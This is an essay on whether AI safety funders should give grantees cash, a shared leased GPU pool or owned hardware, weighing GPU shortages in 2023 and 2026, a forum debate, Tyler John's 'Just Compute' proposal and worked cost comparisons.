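Even if the 2023 shortage did not persuade safety funders to pay for clusters, it may have given them a good reason to. A cash grant is of little use to a researcher who can't find a machine to rent with it. The argument from scarcity can be set out in four steps:

1. Some safety research needs GPUs at particular times.
2. During a shortage, money does not secure GPUs at those times.
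3. A funder can lease or buy GPUs in quantities that a small group cannot.
4. Therefore, funders should hold GPUs and share them among the groups they support.

### Testing the argument from scarcity

The first premise is true of some projects. A team with a conference deadline or an expiring grant can't wait a year for the market to recover. But theorists need no GPUs, and many experiments can run more slowly on fewer machines. Deadlines also weaken the conclusion, because shared clusters fill up just before them. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that Australia's public supercomputers are overstretched, so academics there are turning to private facilities that may not suit them.

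Whether a group with money could get GPUs in 2023 depended on what it wanted. Late that year, smaller cloud providers rented out single A100s for about $2.60 an hour, but hardly any provider would rent out linked nodes for two weeks. The claim that money couldn't secure GPUs was closer to being generally true in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis found on-demand machines sold out for every type of GPU. Even then, customers who already had contracts could often renew them.

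The third premise rests mostly on cost. Leasing 64 H100s for a year at late-2023 prices cost about $1.67 million, which Open Philanthropy could afford and most of its grantees could not. This shows that somebody has to make a large commitment, but a funder can give the money to a nonprofit that signs the lease itself, which is roughly what happened at the Center for AI Safety. Even $1.67 million would not have made anyone an important customer, since typical contracts at the specialist clouds were worth $10 million to $50 million. In 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, providers could demand larger prepayments and choose start and end dates that suited their own stock.

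The argument also depends on an unstated assumption about timing. A funder that waits until GPUs are scarce has to queue with other buyers. With lead times of 36 to 52 weeks, an H100 server ordered in August 2023 would have arrived between April and August 2024, after the acute shortage had ended. A lease might have started sooner, but probably not in time for the worst months. Scarcity is therefore a reason to hold GPUs before a shortage begins, though the funder would then have to pay for idle machines in ordinary years.

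### A debate about a shared cluster before the shortage

Safety researchers had argued about this before GPUs ran short. One of them asked colleagues on an online forum how much they would use a cluster run by an organisation independent of any university. Researchers were losing hours to managing small numbers of servers, and university rules made it hard to buy equipment or pay engineers competitive salaries. The proposal was mainly a response to these problems rather than to a shortage of chips. A larger organisation could hire better engineers and run more machines at a lower cost per machine. The researcher also listed problems with the idea: somebody would have to decide who got access, some groups already had large university clusters, and nobody had volunteered to run the organisation.

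Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that funders should pay researchers' cloud bills rather than run a cluster. His main example was a Google programme that gave researchers free time on its TPU chips. Recipients still had to pay for the ordinary cloud services around the TPUs, such as storage. According to Gwern, many could not get even $500 a month for this, although it would have given them more than $50,000 a month of TPU time.

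The author was largely persuaded, but worried that Google could end a charitable programme at any time, so a shared cluster still seemed safer in the medium to long term. Gwern answered that researchers would then be no worse off than before, apart from some time lost learning Google's system. They would have to pay normal prices, whereas a cluster bought as a precaution would be ageing the whole time. He thought that renting was always strongly favoured over buying in this field. Leo Gao of EleutherAI suggested a third option, asking EleutherAI for some of the compute it already had.

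Gwern's fallback assumed that machines could be rented at normal prices. In 2023 that was usually true of single A100s but not of linked nodes, so for groups that needed linked nodes, the author's more cautious view was right for about a year. The TPU programme may have been a better choice than most, since TPUs that Google had already installed did not depend on deliveries from Nvidia.

Prices at first supported Gwern's argument about ageing. One-year H100 prices fell by 43 per cent between late 2023 and October 2025, so anyone who had waited paid less. Prices rose again in early 2026, but hardware does eventually become unattractive. *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (University of Manchester, 2026) reports that demand exceeds capacity on the newer nodes of Bede, a system that several English universities share, while its V100s, the generation before the A100, have spare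 capacity. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, so it took much longer than a typical grant lasts to become unattractive.

The worry about withdrawal turned out to apply to researchers who rely on shared clusters that others pay for, as well as to those who rely on Google's donations. The Center for AI Safety's main funder left within a year of the cluster's opening, and the cluster later shrank by more than two-thirds. When Bede's funding ended in July 2026, six of the eight universities paid to keep it running for another year, and outside users lost their allocation.

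### Tyler John's "Just Compute"

Tyler John proposed a far larger scheme in *Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post appeared no later than June 2025, when H100s were getting cheaper. Under his proposal, a nonprofit would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give academics and other nonprofits time on them for work on AI safety, AI ethics, scientific applications and other topics. John thought this would let good researchers do such work without joining a large AI company. He also thought many kinds of donor would support it, especially if they could choose the field their money went to.

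He also hoped to slow the leading AI companies by using up chips they would otherwise buy. This is the weakest part of the case. A purchase of $1 billion, or about 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each, would have equalled about 5 per cent of the $18.4 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in during the three months to January 2024. A large charitable buyer would more likely have displaced startups and universities, because the companies with the most money would be the last to run short.

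One commenter asked why a single organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and judge grant applications, and why researchers would want credits for its cluster rather than dollars, which they could spend at any cloud company or on something other than computing. This is a strong objection in a normal market. A group with $100,000 may get more from a research engineer than from GPUs, and it usually knows better than its funder which it needs.

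Computing time can be worth more to a research group than the cash the funder spent on it, if the funder gets a bulk discount or the group can't buy the time at all. Both were true of linked H100s in late 2023. Free access to a funder's cluster also avoids the overhead that many universities charge on cloud rental, though private funders may already pay a lower overhead rate.

Another reply defended hardware as an investment. If AI systems learn to do valuable scientific research, GPU-hours could become much more expensive. Cloud credits are money set aside for computing, so they would buy less, while an organisation that owned its chips could carry on as before. The reply added that there might be better ways to bet on rising GPU-hour prices. Nvidia shares are the obvious one, but a profit on them would be little help if providers had no GPU-hours left to sell.

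Prices since 2023 suggest that providing chips makes more sense as a way to fix costs than as a bet on prices. A one-year lease signed in October 2025 looked like a good deal by March 2026, but one signed in late 2023 looked expensive a year later. If a funder's grantees will need roughly the same number of GPU-hours whatever happens, it can reasonably fix the price in advance and accept that half the time it will pay more than it needed to. A funder that does this without particular users in mind is speculating on GPU prices.

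John accepted that operating a data centre was probably far too much work. He had wanted one to secure a dependable supply and to take chips from AI companies rather than from other cloud customers. Without the data centre, his proposal is a large leased pool with staff to choose the users, which is much closer to what the Center for AI Safety had already built. He was less troubled by the argument for giving cash, because he thought specialising in compute would make the nonprofit efficient and easy to explain to donors. Another objection was that donors would rather pay for their favourite research than for a mixture. John answered that most large donors have neither the time nor the expertise to pick projects. That is a good reason to have a specialist grantmaker, but the grantmaker could still give cash.

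### What a $100,000 grant would buy

A funder with $100,000 for one group's computing can give the group cash to rent H100s by the hour, or put the money into a one-year lease that several groups share. The value of the lease depends on how many of its hours researchers use. The table is based on 60 per cent use, with 40 and 80 per cent shown for comparison. The hourly rental price is from SemiAnalysis's composite index, and the lease price is the middle of SemiAnalysis's one-year range.

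| When the funder pays | Cash, rented by the hour | Lease, 40% used | Lease, 60% used | Lease, 80% used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 ($6.62 and $2.98) | 15,100, if machines can be found | 13,400 | 20,100 | 26,800 |
| October 2025 ($2.84 and $1.70) | 35,200 | 23,500 | 35,300 | 47,100 |
| March 2026 (sold out and $2.35) | Almost none at once | 17,000 | 25,500 | 34,000 |

In late 2023, the lease gave more GPU-hours than cash if researchers used more than 45 per cent of its hours, and a third more if they used 60 per cent. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on two nodes for two weeks takes 5,376 GPU-hours, so cash would have covered nearly three such runs and the lease, at 60 per cent use, nearly four. By October 2025, the two options were equal at 60 per cent use, and the lease gave more GPU-hours only if researchers used more than that.

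The 60 per cent utilisation rate is a guess, and a funder should check it against its own users. Nova DasSarma guessed only about half for laboratories' own GPUs, and the figure for Delta's new H100s was about 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, the lease would still have been narrowly better in 2023, providing 16,800 GPU-hours, but in October 2025 it would have provided fewer than the alternative, 29,400 against 35,200. Pooling should raise utilisation, and it lets a group use many GPUs at once. A group with $100,000 could have leased fewer than four H100s for a year on its own in late 2023, but in a pool of 64 it could have used 16 for a fortnight and then none for a while.

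The hourly prices in the table are less certain than they look, because the composite index only approximates on-demand prices. At CoreWeave's listed price of $4.25, the 2023 grant would have bought 23,500 GPU-hours, more than the lease at 60 per cent use. At Lambda's $2.40 it would have bought 41,700, more than any lease at the market price could provide even in constant use. SemiAnalysis separately gives a range of on-demand prices for October 2025. At the middle of that range, cash would have bought about 38,500 hours, again more than the lease.

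Even with good data, estimates of how much computing a grant can buy depend on which price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A $100,000 grant would buy about 36,500 GPU-hours at the first price and 28,300 at the second.

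Older chips narrow the gap further. At $2.60 an hour, the 2023 grant would have bought about 38,500 hours on single A100s. Since an H100 is 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast in training, that equals 16,000 to 24,000 H100-hours, about the same as the lease. A group whose experiments fitted on one GPU had little to gain from a funder's cluster, even at the height of the shortage. The lease was valuable to groups that needed linked nodes, mainly because the machines were available.

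### What the 2026 shortage means for funders

The 2026 shortage is a stronger argument for holding capacity than the 2023 one, because GPUs were harder to rent by the hour. A group that received $100,000 in March 2026 and had no existing contract could have bought almost no GPU time straight away. If its funder had spent that money on a one-year lease in October 2025, the group would have had its share of the machines until autumn 2026, or about 35,300 GPU-hours at 60 per cent use. A lease signed in March would have provided 25,500 GPU-hours, if the funder could have found a provider with GPUs to lease.

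A lease protects a funder only until it expires. A funder whose one-year lease on a pool of GPUs ended in March 2026 would have had to renew at about $2.35 per GPU-hour, up from roughly $1.95 a year earlier, on terms set by the provider. A funder could reduce this risk by splitting the pool into several leases that end at different times, so that it never has to replace all of its GPUs when they are scarce or expensive.

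The rental price of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A group that spent that month waiting for its university to process a $100,000 grant would have been able to rent about 6,700 fewer GPU-hours with the money.

By the end of November, people renting the newest chips faced the opposite danger. Multi-year contract prices for some of these chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Information. The article attributes the fall to a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, caused by new American export controls, and to weaker demand from AI companies, caused by more expensive loans and slow data-centre construction. SpaceX cut its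 price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12.

A funder that signed a three-year lease just before such a fall would pay 43 to 67 per cent more than one that signed just after. It could try to sublet, but others were already doing so. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, based on conversations with people who buy and sell GPU capacity, suggests that some startups had committed to more capacity than they could use.

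The fall may not have helped many safety groups yet, because groups on small budgets are more likely to rent H100s and H200s, and rental prices for those chips were still rising in the last week of November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Even so, the sequence of events makes it harder to draw a lesson from the spring of 2026, since funders feel the most pressure to sign a long lease during a shortage, when leases cost the most.

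### Choosing between cash, a leased pool and ownership

Cash suits groups that do theory, test models through paid APIs or need one GPU at a time, as well as new groups that don't yet know what they will need. Such groups made up a large part of the safety field in 2023, so cash was a sensible default even during the shortage. Funders can make cash grants more useful at little cost by letting grantees move money between salaries and computing, and by paying quickly when prices are rising.

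A leased pool suits several groups that each need linked nodes for a few weeks at a time. Together they should be able to use at least half of the hours, and preferably 60 per cent or more, because otherwise the lease is an expensive way to guarantee access when GPUs are plentiful. The funder should also be willing to commit for longer than one grant cycle. Hiring an engineer to run the pool, at the salary FAR.AI advertised, would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of 64 H100s at late-2023 prices. Machines bought rather than leased would also lose resale value.

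Buying hardware requires steadier use and a longer wait than leasing it. An eight-H100 server cost about $250,000. With 10 to 15 per cent set aside for power and hosting, $100,000 would have bought a share of one equal to just under three GPUs. Used 60 per cent of the time for three years, that share would have provided 43,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the one-year lease gave. Only about a third of those hours would have come in the first year, though, and a server ordered in 2023 might have taken most of that year to arrive. Buying hardware therefore helps little in a shortage that has already begun, though it is good protection against the next one.

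It is also the only one of the three arrangements that lets a group keep its GPUs when a funder stops supporting it, provided that the group owns them and has somewhere to put them. Universities meet these conditions more easily than small nonprofits do. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* that Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a cluster roughly as large as the Kempner Institute's, which has about 1,100 GPUs. The Kempner Institute gives its affiliates priority on its machines, but the new cluster would be open to the whole university, which probably has enough users to keep it busy. A funder that wanted safety researchers to own hardware could follow Open Philanthropy's early grants at Berkeley and pay for servers that a university houses, with a written agreement on how much of the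 servers' time is reserved for safety work.
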